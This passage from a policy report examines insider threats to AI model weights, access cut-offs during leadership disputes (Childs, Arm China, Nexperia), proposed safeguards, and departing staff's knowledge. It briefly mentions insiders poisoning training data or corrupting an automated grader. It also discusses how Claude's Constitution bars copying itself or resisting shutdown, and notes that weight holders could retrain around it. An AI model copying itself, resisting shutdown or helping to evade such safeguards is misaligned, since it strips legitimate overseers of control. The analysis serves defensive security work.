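The limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent sabotage, because an insider can delete checkpoints or corrupt a training run without sending anything out. Other parts of the SL5 draft help more. Testing and signing every program that enters an enclave would give reviewers a chance to catch something like Davis Lu's kill switch, and a company could add checkpoint deletion to its list of commands that need two approvals. But the draft's checks on incoming data focus on material from outside the company. An employee who prepares the training data could poison it after those checks, and a reviewer may not notice a small change to how an automated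 grader scores answers. Thiergart and colleagues name integrity and availability as goals, both of which RAND's study left out.

### How close companies are, and what it costs them

Estimates of companies' current security are informal. In her talk in May 2025, Thiergart said that most leading AI companies were at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3, a few were starting on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She added that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above. If she was right, most of these companies had only just begun to build the protections against insiders that SL3 requires.

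About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with two steps towards SL4: letting only approved programs run, and limiting outbound data. However, Anthropic enforces the data limit through its network settings, while RAND's SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. There is some evidence that OpenAI has taken similar steps, but it is less detailed.

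SL3 is defined as the level that should stop a disgruntled employee, but this rating is an outsider's judgement of the companies' security as a whole. A company could deserve it for its defences against criminals while 300 people can still read the weights. Companies haven't published the figures needed to check this, such as how many employees can make a full copy.

No company is at SL5. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. He now proposes that the US government spend tens of billions of dollars on such facilities. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies, with a target date of 2028.

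Slower research is the main reason companies give up some of this protection, though nobody seems to have measured the slowdown. RAND noted that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work inside need full access to the weights, and so fail its SL3 rules. A researcher used to trying an idea in ten minutes might wait a day for a security review. Under the SL5 draft, a company could not link enclaves at different sites by network, which may rule out training one model across several data centres. Thiergart said in her talk that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few top engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

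Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces make such a cut less disruptive, because researchers who can do their jobs without reading the weight file lose little when the company withdraws permission to read it.

Competition pushes companies to spend less on security. Nevo points out that a company bears the full cost of its security but only part of the harm if someone steals its models, and that it falls behind if its rivals spend less. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes securing the riskiest internal models first, such as versions without safeguards, and asking staff what working conditions they could accept. Starting with those models could protect against insiders with little disruption, since presumably few people need them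 every day.

The SL5 project aims to let a company move to the highest security level within six months of deciding to. That might be fast enough for a company that sees its models becoming more dangerous. But a board that decides to remove its chief executive the next day will have only the controls already in place.

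## Who may order access cut off when two sides claim to be in charge?

Every procedure for cutting off access begins with an order and is written for cases where someone has undisputed authority to give it. NIST's rules on termination, for example, apply once a person's employment has ended, but in a leadership dispute the two sides may disagree about whether it has. No AI company is known to have published a rule for this situation, so the evidence in this section comes from a city government and two chip companies, and the assessment of remedies is mostly inference.

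### How an order reaches an administrator

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The company's bylaws set out how much notice a meeting needs, how many directors must attend, and whether they can act in writing without meeting. A vote that breaks those rules may be void, which gives a dismissed leader grounds to contest it. A founder who holds most of the shareholder votes may be able to replace the directors who tried to remove him.

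OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's Court of Chancery can rule on who validly holds a company office. It often orders both sides to leave things as they are while it considers the case. But even a fast case usually takes weeks, and an administrator may have only minutes to decide whether to cut off someone's access.

A board seldom deals with security staff directly. Its decision normally goes to the company secretary or chief lawyer, who records the vote, then to an interim chief executive, then to the head of security, who instructs an administrator. Most of these people worked for the leader until the dismissal, and any of them may doubt the vote or be unreachable. The dismissed leader can also phone the administrator and say that the vote was illegal.

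An administrator who receives conflicting orders risks either locking out the rightful managers or leaving a dismissed person with access. A lockout is usually reversible if someone else still has administrator rights, but copying the weights is not. When it is unclear who is in charge, suspending the most dangerous permissions is therefore safer, as long as both sides lose them. If only one side does, whichever side sends its order first gains control.

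The administrator also takes a personal risk. Computer-crime laws often depend on whether a person had permission. In a leadership dispute, that depends on who was in charge, and a court may not decide that for a year. Refusing everyone's orders can also be a crime, as it was for a San Francisco engineer.

### Three cases from outside AI

| Case | Legal authority | Practical control | Length of the gap | What closed it |
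|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2008 | The city | Terry Childs, a network engineer | 12 days | Childs gave the passwords to the mayor |
| Arm China, 2020–2022 | The board, though the dismissed chief executive was still the registered legal representative | Allen Wu, the dismissed chief executive | Nearly two years | The Shenzhen authorities registered a new representative |
| Nexperia, since 2025 | Court appointees in the Netherlands; contested in China | Headquarters outside China; local managers inside it | 14 months so far | Nothing yet |

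### Terry Childs

Childs ran the network that gave San Francisco's departments their email, databases and internet connection. According to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), by the spring of 2007 he was the only person with administrator access. His manager, Herbert Tong, put off confronting him, partly because he feared Childs would do less work on a project that was nearly finished. When Tong demanded the passwords in early 2008, Childs refused. Childs had also kept the network's settings only in memory that loses its contents without power, so resetting a device would have erased them.

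On 9 July 2008 a senior manager, Richard Robinson, told Childs the city was reassigning him and asked for the passwords. Tong and several technicians were listening on a speakerphone, ready to test them. Childs gave false passwords and said the department's managers were not qualified to have the real ones. The city put him on leave, and for the next 12 days nobody could administer the network. It kept running, but staff couldn't diagnose faults, change settings or connect new departments. They also postponed work on the building's power supply in case the work wiped the network.

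Police arrested Childs on 12 July. On 21 July he gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, through his lawyer, but the city needed more information from him before it could log in.

At trial, Childs argued that the city had no authorised user left after it reassigned him, because nobody else had the skill to run the network. A defence expert did testify that managers generally shouldn't hold this kind of access, and three experts said it was unwise to give out a password over a speakerphone. But managers may still have the right to decide who has access, even if they shouldn't have it themselves. Childs's assistant, Glacier Ybanez, had understood this better in 2007, when he told Childs that he would give managers the codes if they asked, because the codes did not belong to him. The jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user, and the judge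 sentenced him to four years in prison. The appeal court upheld the conviction and an order to repay almost $1.5 million.

The Childs case was simpler than a boardroom fight, in which some of the people demanding passwords might have no right to them, because the city's authority was never seriously in doubt. Childs testified that he wanted to hand over access in a way that could be proven, and he chose the one official whose position nobody could question. An AI company could likewise name such a person in advance.

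### Arm China

Arm China is a joint venture that handles the British chip designer Arm's business in China. In June 2020 its board voted to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest (TechNode, 2022). The vote was 7 to 1, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*. Wu refused to leave. He had the company seal, a stamp that makes a company's documents official in China, and he was still its registered legal representative, the person who can bind the company by signing for it. A bank or customer who checked these usual proofs of authority would have concluded he was in charge.

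The directors' vote made little practical difference for almost two years. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that Arm went to court to get new registration documents and a new seal. Che reports in the *South China Morning Post* that Arm China filed the registration of Liu Renchen as legal representative with the Shenzhen market regulator on 28 April 2022, apparently with the Chinese government's help. The next day Arm (2022) and the other shareholders announced that the board had unanimously approved the change and that Liu and Eric Chen would be co-chief executives.

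Outsiders would still have found it hard to tell who spoke for the company. Yicai Global received an email from Arm China about the unanimous resolution and, shortly afterwards, one from Wu saying that no such board meeting had taken place, according to its article *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On*. Arm China announced Liu's registration on the Chinese social network Weibo. But its official account on another network, WeChat, carried a letter rejecting the change, according to International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO*. More than 430 staff had reportedly signed the letter, saying they would continue to regard Wu as their leader. Wu was still refusing to go the following week, according to ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed*.

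The seal worked as a credential that the board could not quickly revoke. The closest equivalent at an AI company may be the master account with its cloud provider. If the dismissed leader or a loyal colleague is the registered owner of that account, the provider's support staff will probably trust their own records over board minutes they have never seen.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. A Chinese company, Wingtech, owns it. Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister intervened, accusing Zhang of improperly transferring technology, money and other assets to a foreign entity, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The minister barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual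 property, operations or personnel for a year. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* notes that the Dutch government had never before used this power, which dates from 1952.

At about the same time, Zhang's fellow directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to suspend him. *Nexperia* (Hennis, 2025), a lawyer's explanation of the case, reports that the judges suspended him within hours and without hearing Zhang or Wingtech, which the court had never done before. The judges explained afterward that they had needed to "freeze" the situation until a proper hearing a few days later. The court appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of Wingtech's shares to an administrator.

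That settled who could give orders in the Netherlands, but not in China. The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ* quotes a message from that October in which Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees they could refuse any outside instruction that the Chinese company's legal representative hadn't authorised, even if it came through Outlook or Teams.

The two halves then separated their computer systems. Nexperia (2026), speaking for the Dutch headquarters, accuses the Chinese managers of creating unauthorised email addresses from late 2025, removing hard disks from laptops and moving more than 100 computers and other devices to a network outside its control. It also says the Chinese side misappropriated company seals and opened unauthorised bank accounts.

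In October 2025, Nexperia's headquarters denied online claims that it had cut off its Chinese operations' access, according to TechNode's *Nexperia denies allegations of halting salary payments and cutting off China operations* (2025). The Chinese unit said that headquarters disabled the office accounts of every employee in China on the evening of 3 March 2026. According to Reuters, the unit said some production processes were disrupted, but said three days later that most operations had resumed. Headquarters called its action "protective IT measures" and said it had not locked any manufacturing systems.

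If both versions of events are roughly right, disabling everyone's accounts did not restore headquarters' control. The Chinese unit had spent months setting up systems that headquarters couldn't reach, and losing the old accounts gave it another reason to use those systems.

In February 2026 the court kept its measures in place and ordered an investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a rift that had severely disrupted Nexperia's production chain. By November, the court-appointed officials were saying that Wingtech in effect controlled the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). On 11 November the court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China,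 according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech has its own case in the Chinese city of Dongguan, where the court has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan ($315 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

An AI company could split in the same way if it had offices and computers in two countries. A chip factory can only be on one side, but both sides could keep a copy of the weights. Each could then keep running the same model, even if a court in the other country ordered it to stop.

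### A written rule on whose instruction counts

Before a bank changes who may sign for a company's account, it normally asks for a board resolution certified by the company secretary. One proposal is to apply the same test to AI systems. Security staff would remove a chief executive's access only after receiving a certified resolution and confirming it with two directors, using phone numbers the staff had recorded beforehand.

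The rule would need to name a substitute in case the secretary takes a side. It would also need to state whether an interim chief executive can reverse the board's decision, a question that arose at OpenAI in 2023 when Mira Murati told Altman she had rehired him.

A rule like this would stop impostors and prevent a dismissed leader from cancelling the order with a phone call. It would also give the administrator a defence if a court later found the vote invalid.

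One faction could abuse the rule by holding a hurried meeting without the other directors and certifying the result. Security staff can check that a resolution is genuine, but they can't judge whether the meeting was lawful, which Wu disputed in 2022. A chief executive who expected to be dismissed might rewrite the rule first, so only the board should be able to change it, and changes should take effect after a delay. The Chinese managers' message at Nexperia was also a written rule on whose instructions counted, but one side issued it after the fight began. Both sides are more likely to respect a rule they accepted before they knew which of them it would favour.

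### Emergency accounts with several holders

Emergency accounts and splitting an important key among several people are both established practices. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, divides the means of recovering the internet's master naming key among volunteers from different countries. Dividing control of an AI company's emergency account between the likely sides of a leadership dispute is only a proposal.

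Suppose two executives, two outside directors and a law firm each hold one share, and any three shares open the account. Either pair can open it with the law firm's help, but not alone. This prevents a lockout by a single administrator, such as Childs, or by one side acting alone. It also gives the law firm the deciding vote, so a faction could abuse the arrangement by winning the firm over or by choosing a friendly one at the start. Requiring four shares would remove that deciding vote, but either pair could then keep the account closed.

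The emergency account should be able to restore logins but not export weights, because otherwise any three holders could copy the model. Someone also has to test the account. When Childs went away, he used to leave Tong a sealed envelope that he said held the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove that he hadn't used them, so he never learned whether they worked.

### A temporary freeze on copying or deleting weights

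Courts and governments already freeze companies' affairs during disputes, as both the Dutch minister and the Enterprise Chamber did. Storage systems can commonly lock a file so that no one can delete it before a set date. An automatic freeze on model weights when a leadership dispute begins would combine the two, but it is still only a proposal.

During the freeze, nobody could move weights out of the protected systems, delete a checkpoint or change who had permission to do either. Staff could still use the models and continue training. The restriction on copying would have to apply only to transfers out of the protected systems, because software must copy the weights into the memory of many chips to run the model. Keeping every checkpoint for a few days should be affordable. If a training run saved 2 terabytes every hour, five days without deletions would add 240 terabytes, which is modest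 for a large training cluster.

A freeze prevents the two harms that are hardest to repair, which are someone copying the weights outside the company and the loss of the only good checkpoint. It doesn't protect source code or research notes on a laptop, or settle who is in charge. It also favours whoever is running the company when the freeze begins. A dismissed chief executive whose supporters still operated the systems could start a freeze and keep renewing it to delay a handover. The company could reduce this risk by letting either side start a freeze only once, for perhaps 72 hours, and requiring a court order or both sides' agreement to extend it.

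Nexperia's freeze was a legal order, and the headquarters' account suggests the Chinese managers may have started separating their systems while it was in force. An AI company's storage system would need to enforce a freeze itself and prevent any administrator from lifting it alone.

### A neutral custodian

Courts regularly appoint outsiders to hold a company's shares or run its affairs temporarily. Delaware's courts can appoint a custodian when directors or shareholders are deadlocked, and the Dutch court's administrator still holds most of Nexperia's shares. Software customers commonly pay a third party to keep a supplier's source code in case the supplier fails. The proposed custodian for model weights during a leadership dispute would extend these practices.

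A custodian prevents either faction from using its control of the company to win the dispute. At Nexperia, the court took away Wingtech's voting majority but not its ownership, and left it one share so that it could attend meetings and see shareholder information. An AI company's custodian could similarly approve or refuse exports of the weights without owning them. Holding part of a key would be safer than holding a full copy of the weights, which would give thieves another target.

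The process for appointing a custodian is open to abuse, because a faction that reaches a court first may get its preferred measures before the other side can speak. Hennis notes that acting without a hearing may conflict with the right to a fair trial, and Just Auto reports that Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court partly for that reason. According to Hennis, the court acted without one because US export restrictions and the minister's order had put Nexperia's operations in immediate danger. Acting this quickly seems justified if a full hearing follows within days, as it did here.

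A custodian may also stop looking neutral over time. Nexperia's officials are now sounding out investors about buying a majority or minority stake. Wingtech accuses them of planning an "expropriation", which they deny, saying they have not decided to reduce its ownership. Either way, a temporary appointment has begun to affect who may own the company permanently. A custodian at an AI company would also depend on its engineers to carry out orders, just as the board does.

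### Terms binding cloud providers

When two people claim the same bank account, the bank can often hold the money and ask a court to decide who should get it. Cloud providers could promise something similar in their contracts. Once notified of a leadership dispute, the provider would keep the service running but refuse to delete stored weights, make unusually large transfers or change the owner of the master account. It would lift these restrictions only on a court order or a joint instruction from both sides. Some contracts between AI companies and cloud providers may already include such a term, but most are confidential, so the idea is offered here as a proposal.

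This would prevent a faction from taking over the company's systems by persuading the provider's support staff. It would also work even if every administrator inside the company had taken a side. But a faction could send a false notice to block a planned move to another provider. The contract could require a director to sign the notice and could make the company liable for the cost of a false notice.

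The provider may also have interests of its own. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier and largest investor, and it offered jobs to one side of the dispute. The terms should therefore leave such a provider as little discretion as possible. They would also have to specify which country's courts the provider must obey, because a provider with data centres in two countries could receive incompatible orders, much as Nexperia and Wingtech have from Amsterdam and Dongguan. A company that owns its data centres would have no outside provider to rely on.

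### What Anthropic asks of Claude

AI agents that manage accounts or training systems could also receive conflicting orders. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), a statement of values and priorities. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, but adds that this does not mean obeying anyone who "has gained control over Claude's weights or training process".

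If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, Anthropic wants it to stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown.

This provision fits cases of theft, or of an employee secretly retraining the model, but it is much less useful when a board and a chief executive each honestly believe that the other has no authority. Anthropic gives its own official decision-making processes the final say when the people directing Claude disagree about safety, but in a leadership dispute both sides would claim to represent those processes. Claude would have to judge their claims from messages and documents that either side could supply. It would usually have less information than a human administrator, who can phone a director.

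Refusing to help either side can still favor one of them. Suppose Claude is helping to cancel a dismissed executive's credentials when it receives evidence that the dismissal was invalid. If it stops halfway, the executive keeps whatever access remains, but if it has just finished, refusing to do more leaves the executive locked out. A company could reduce this problem by giving its AI agents the same written rule as its security staff and limiting the agents to steps that a person can reverse. Whoever held the weights could still get around these instructions by retraining the model or running a version that Anthropic had never trained to follow the constitution.

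## What can departing staff take in their heads, and what can a company do about it?

Former employees still remember what they worked on after a company cancels all their credentials. A court can order them to hand over a laptop or delete a file, but it cannot remove what they know. The evidence from AI companies consists mostly of lawsuits about copied files, because copying leaves records, so claims about remembered knowledge rest more on reasoning.

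### What a person can remember

Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, but a departing engineer can remember a model's architecture or a short algorithm, as RAND and Thiergart pointed out. The engineer may also remember which mixture of training data worked best, or at what size a promising technique stopped working.

A rival that learns what departing staff remember can skip some research, but it still has to write the code, collect the data and pay for the training. Stolen weights would save it both the research and the training. Memory is also inexact and becomes outdated as the field moves on.

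Knowing which experiments failed can be worth as much as knowing which succeeded. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to fix a fault in training, only one of them works, and each costs $1 million to test. A rival that tests them in random order will need 10.5 tests on average. If a new recruit remembers ten that failed, the average falls to 5.5, which saves about $5 million. The recruit could pass this on in one conversation. The rival's finished model would contain nothing from the ten rejected methods, so the former employer would have almost no way to show that anyone had used the information.

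What a person may lawfully do with knowledge depends on which kind it is.

| Kind | Example | Use at a rival | The company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run | Lawful | It can only try to keep the person |
| Trade secret in memory | The exact data mixture behind an unreleased model | Unlawful without permission | It has rights, but little evidence |
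| Copied document | A file listing that mixture | Unlawful without permission | Logs may show the copying, and a court can order deletion |

US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that the weights of leading models and the methods used to train them "comfortably satisfy" this definition. A person can misappropriate a trade secret without writing it down. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), for example, the supreme court of Washington State held that taking a client list in memory was no different in law from taking it on paper.

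A departing researcher's skills can be hard to separate from her employer's secrets. After three years of training models, she may choose good settings by instinct, without knowing how much of that instinct comes from the employer's confidential results. She can promise not to repeat a particular number, but she can't undo its effect on her judgement.

### Barret Zoph and Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a weekend in 2023, left the company in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, also from OpenAI, were among her co-founders, and Zoph became chief technology officer. By January 2026 investors had put about $2 billion into the company. It lost both men on the same day that month, and two accounts of why soon appeared.

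Thinking Machines' side says it dismissed Zoph for misconduct. On Wednesday 14 January, Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with him and named Soumith Chintala as his successor. She told staff the reason was "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* reports that an anonymous source told Wired that Zoph had passed confidential company information to competitors.

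Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced the same day that Zoph, Metz and a colleague, Sam Schoenholz, were returning to OpenAI, and said their hiring had been in progress for several weeks. In a memo to staff, she wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. She mentioned the reports about ethics and added, "We do not share these concerns." Zoph later said publicly that Thinking Machines fired him only after it learned he was leaving, and that it never told him unethical conduct was the reason.

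At least two more researchers were reported to be leaving the next day, one of them for OpenAI. Zoph was leading OpenAI's sales of AI to businesses when he left in June after only about five months there, according to AI Directory's *Barret Zoph leaves OpenAI after five months* (2026). In August, Google hired him as a vice-president of research to work on its Gemini models, according to 杨's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力 Gemini 研发* (2026).

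Nobody has established publicly that Zoph disclosed anything confidential. The allegation comes from one unnamed person, and the published reports don't specify what the information was, which competitor received it, or whether it was a file or something said in conversation. It is also unclear whether Murati was referring to this allegation when she spoke of unethical conduct. *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (2026), an article from The Verge, instead links his exit to reports of an undisclosed relationship with a colleague. Simo's statement is weak evidence against the allegation, because she did not say that OpenAI had investigated and the company had an interest in defending someone it had just hired.

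If Simo's timeline is right, Zoph was discussing a job at a rival for weeks while he was still in charge of his employer's technology. This is ordinary for someone looking for work, and it doesn't imply that he revealed anything. But he could keep learning his employer's plans during those weeks, and cancelling his logins on the Wednesday could not remove anything he had learned. In under two years, he moved from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then to Google, and he presumably remembers a good deal about how each trains models.

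### How trade secret law handles memory

When someone like Zoph joins a rival, the former employer may suspect that its secrets will be useful in the new job. In some US states, it can ask a court to act on that suspicion under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which holds that the two jobs are so similar that the person can't help using what they know. California's courts reject the doctrine. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* traces this to a 2002 case, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, in which the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors. In California, a company has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret, not just that they remember it.

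Elon Musk's company xAI has tested these rules in two lawsuits. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its chatbot, Grok, and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he uploaded its entire source code to a personal account. The first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is that he broke two contracts, a confidentiality agreement and a certificate he signed on leaving. xAI's departing staff sign this certificate to confirm that they have returned or deleted everything confidential.

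The court acted within a week. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from communicating about generative AI with OpenAI's staff until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. OpenAI withdrew the job offer. This was about as strong a remedy as a company worried about a departing engineer could hope for. But xAI would have had little basis for such an order without evidence of copied files, and a judge can't make the end of a ban depend on deleting what someone remembers.

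The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Li then invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, which made it harder for xAI to find out where its code had gone. There is no public report that prosecutors have charged him, and xAI's suit against him doesn't appear to have reached a final judgment.

xAI's second suit, against OpenAI, has gone badly. It alleged that OpenAI had hired eight of its engineers and executives in quick succession as part of a scheme to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied encouraging any theft. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. As she wrote in the ruling, quoted by Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, Li and another engineer had moved source code to their own devices, but "there is no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so". The order against Li had also weakened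 the claim against OpenAI, because he never started work there and so could not have used the code on its behalf.

xAI tried again, this time alleging that OpenAI had encouraged a new recruit to discuss his work at xAI. That allegation is closer to the problem of memory, since it concerned what a person said rather than what he copied. In June, Lin dismissed the case without allowing another attempt. She ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging the theft of secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). At most, she found, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

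Lin decided only that xAI's allegations, even if true, did not amount to a case. She did not decide whether any secrets reached OpenAI. xAI has appealed, arguing in its opening brief of August 2026 that she set "an impossibly high bar" and gave wrongdoers a way to avoid liability (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)). OpenAI wants xAI to pay more than $1 million towards its legal costs. If the ruling stands, a company in xAI's position will need specific evidence that a rival sought or used its secrets, and it usually can't get the rival's internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed.

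Proving use would be difficult even with those documents. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case about self-driving cars in which the company WeRide accused its former chief executive of copying its code and founding a competitor. The competitor showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. An expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court granted WeRide a preliminary injunction. This inference is weaker for large language models, because every leading company constantly releases new capabilities. In other software cases, identical bugs have revealed copying, but someone who rebuilds a method from memory will make new bugs.

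### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Criminal law carries heavier penalties but requires stronger proof. Ding, the former Google engineer, is the best-known defendant in a case about AI secrets. From May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded confidential material from Google's network to a personal account, according to trial evidence described in VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the material to his own computer. A review of his last 30 days at Google would have missed the uploads, which had ended eight months earlier.

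A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government (Reuters). He upheld the theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

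Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that invests in start-ups. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in them and may discourage investors from backing a thief, which a prison sentence for the thief might not do.

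Ding's prosecution took two and a half years from arrest to sentence, by which time many of the methods in an AI company's files would be out of date. It may still deter others, since few engineers would accept even a year in prison. But the evidence against him was thousands of pages in an account he controlled. If he had read the same pages at work and described the useful parts from memory to his new colleagues, prosecutors would have needed testimony from one of those colleagues or a message repeating what he said.

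### Keeping people away from rivals

A company could avoid the problem of proof by stopping people from joining a competitor at all. Employers in many places use non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, won't enforce nearly all such agreements, with exceptions mainly for people selling a business. Confidentiality agreements remain valid there, but they can't forbid people to use their general skills, and a court may treat an overly broad one as a disguised non-compete.

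In Britain and some other countries, an employer can combine a long notice period with garden leave, during which the employee stays on the payroll but does no work and can't start a job elsewhere. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind also held some British staff to non-compete terms, in some cases for a year.

Such delays help because knowledge ages. If a method's value to a rival halves every h months, the share left after g months of leave is:

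share left = 2^(−g/h)

If knowledge of a particular method lost half its value every six months (an invented figure), it would keep about 71% of its value after three months of leave and 25% after a year. The company has to pay a full salary during the leave, which may be millions of dollars for a leading researcher, and a year's leave costs the researcher a year in a fast-moving field. General skill ages far more slowly than knowledge of a particular method, so the rival still gets most of what it is probably hiring the person for.

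Garden leave also suits a sudden removal, because the company can cut off all the person's access immediately while still employing them. A board that instead dismisses its chief executive without the notice promised in the contract could free them to join a rival immediately, because English courts have held since *General Billposting v. Atkinson* (1909) that an employer who wrongfully dismisses someone can't hold that person to a non-compete.

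In California an employee can normally resign at once. A company there can offer several months' pay for staying away from competitors, but the employee has to prefer that offer to the new job. Kahn and Goldman quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought the departures from Thinking Machines had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising. A rival with that aim benefits from hiring a founder even if the founder discloses nothing about the old job.

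### What the company can no longer do

A company may also lose the knowledge that departing staff take with them. This is largely why the threat by most of OpenAI's staff to move to Microsoft in 2023 was powerful.

Much of this knowledge is mundane, but losing it can be expensive even if nobody copies or sabotages anything. Suppose a training run becomes unstable. An engineer who was fired last week knew that the usual remedy was to return to a checkpoint from two hours earlier and skip one batch of data. Her former colleagues have the same logs and checkpoints but take two days to work this out. If the cluster has 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving it idle for those two days costs $960,000.

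The case of Terry Childs, the only engineer who could run San Francisco's network, was an extreme form of this dependence, though he was also withholding passwords. Thinking Machines is a more encouraging example. Six months after losing Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, it released a large model that it had trained from scratch (Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026)), and it released another in November. It could evidently still train models without them. But most of its staff had stayed, and Chintala took over as technology chief at once. Some of the work on the first model may also have been done before January, and outsiders can't tell how much sooner the company would have finished it if the three had stayed.

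### Sharing knowledge and restricting it

Companies can reduce their dependence on individuals by writing more down. The best test of a document is whether someone else can use it to restart the system while its author is on holiday. These tests take time that engineers would rather spend on research, and companies have to repeat them as systems change. Good documentation also makes theft easier. A clear explanation of why each training choice works may be worth more to a rival than the code, and an insider can copy it quickly.

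Having at least two people who can run each important system is a stronger protection, since a person can answer questions that no document anticipated. Suppose that a company has 100 engineers and 50 important systems, and that ten engineers chosen at random leave. If each system has one owner, the company should expect to lose the only expert on five of them. With two randomly chosen owners per system, the expected number falls to about 0.5:

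50 × (10/100) × (9/99) ≈ 0.45

Like the two approvers for copying weights, the owners should come from different teams, preferably under different executives, so that they are less likely to leave together. However, the second owner then has to spend perhaps a few hours each week on a system outside their main job.

Restricting knowledge of a model's full recipe to, say, five people means fewer can take it to a rival, but the company depends more heavily on those five. Restrictions also slow research, as Thiergart warned, since a team can't build on a result it hasn't heard of and may pay to repeat another team's failed experiment.

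A company can ease this conflict by teaching many people to operate a system while sharing the research results behind it only with the people who are using them. An engineer can learn to restart a failed run, replace broken machines and restore a checkpoint without learning how the researchers chose the training data. The separation will be imperfect, because an engineer investigating a strange failure often needs to see the settings. But fewer people will know the most valuable secrets, and the company won't depend on one person to keep the cluster running.

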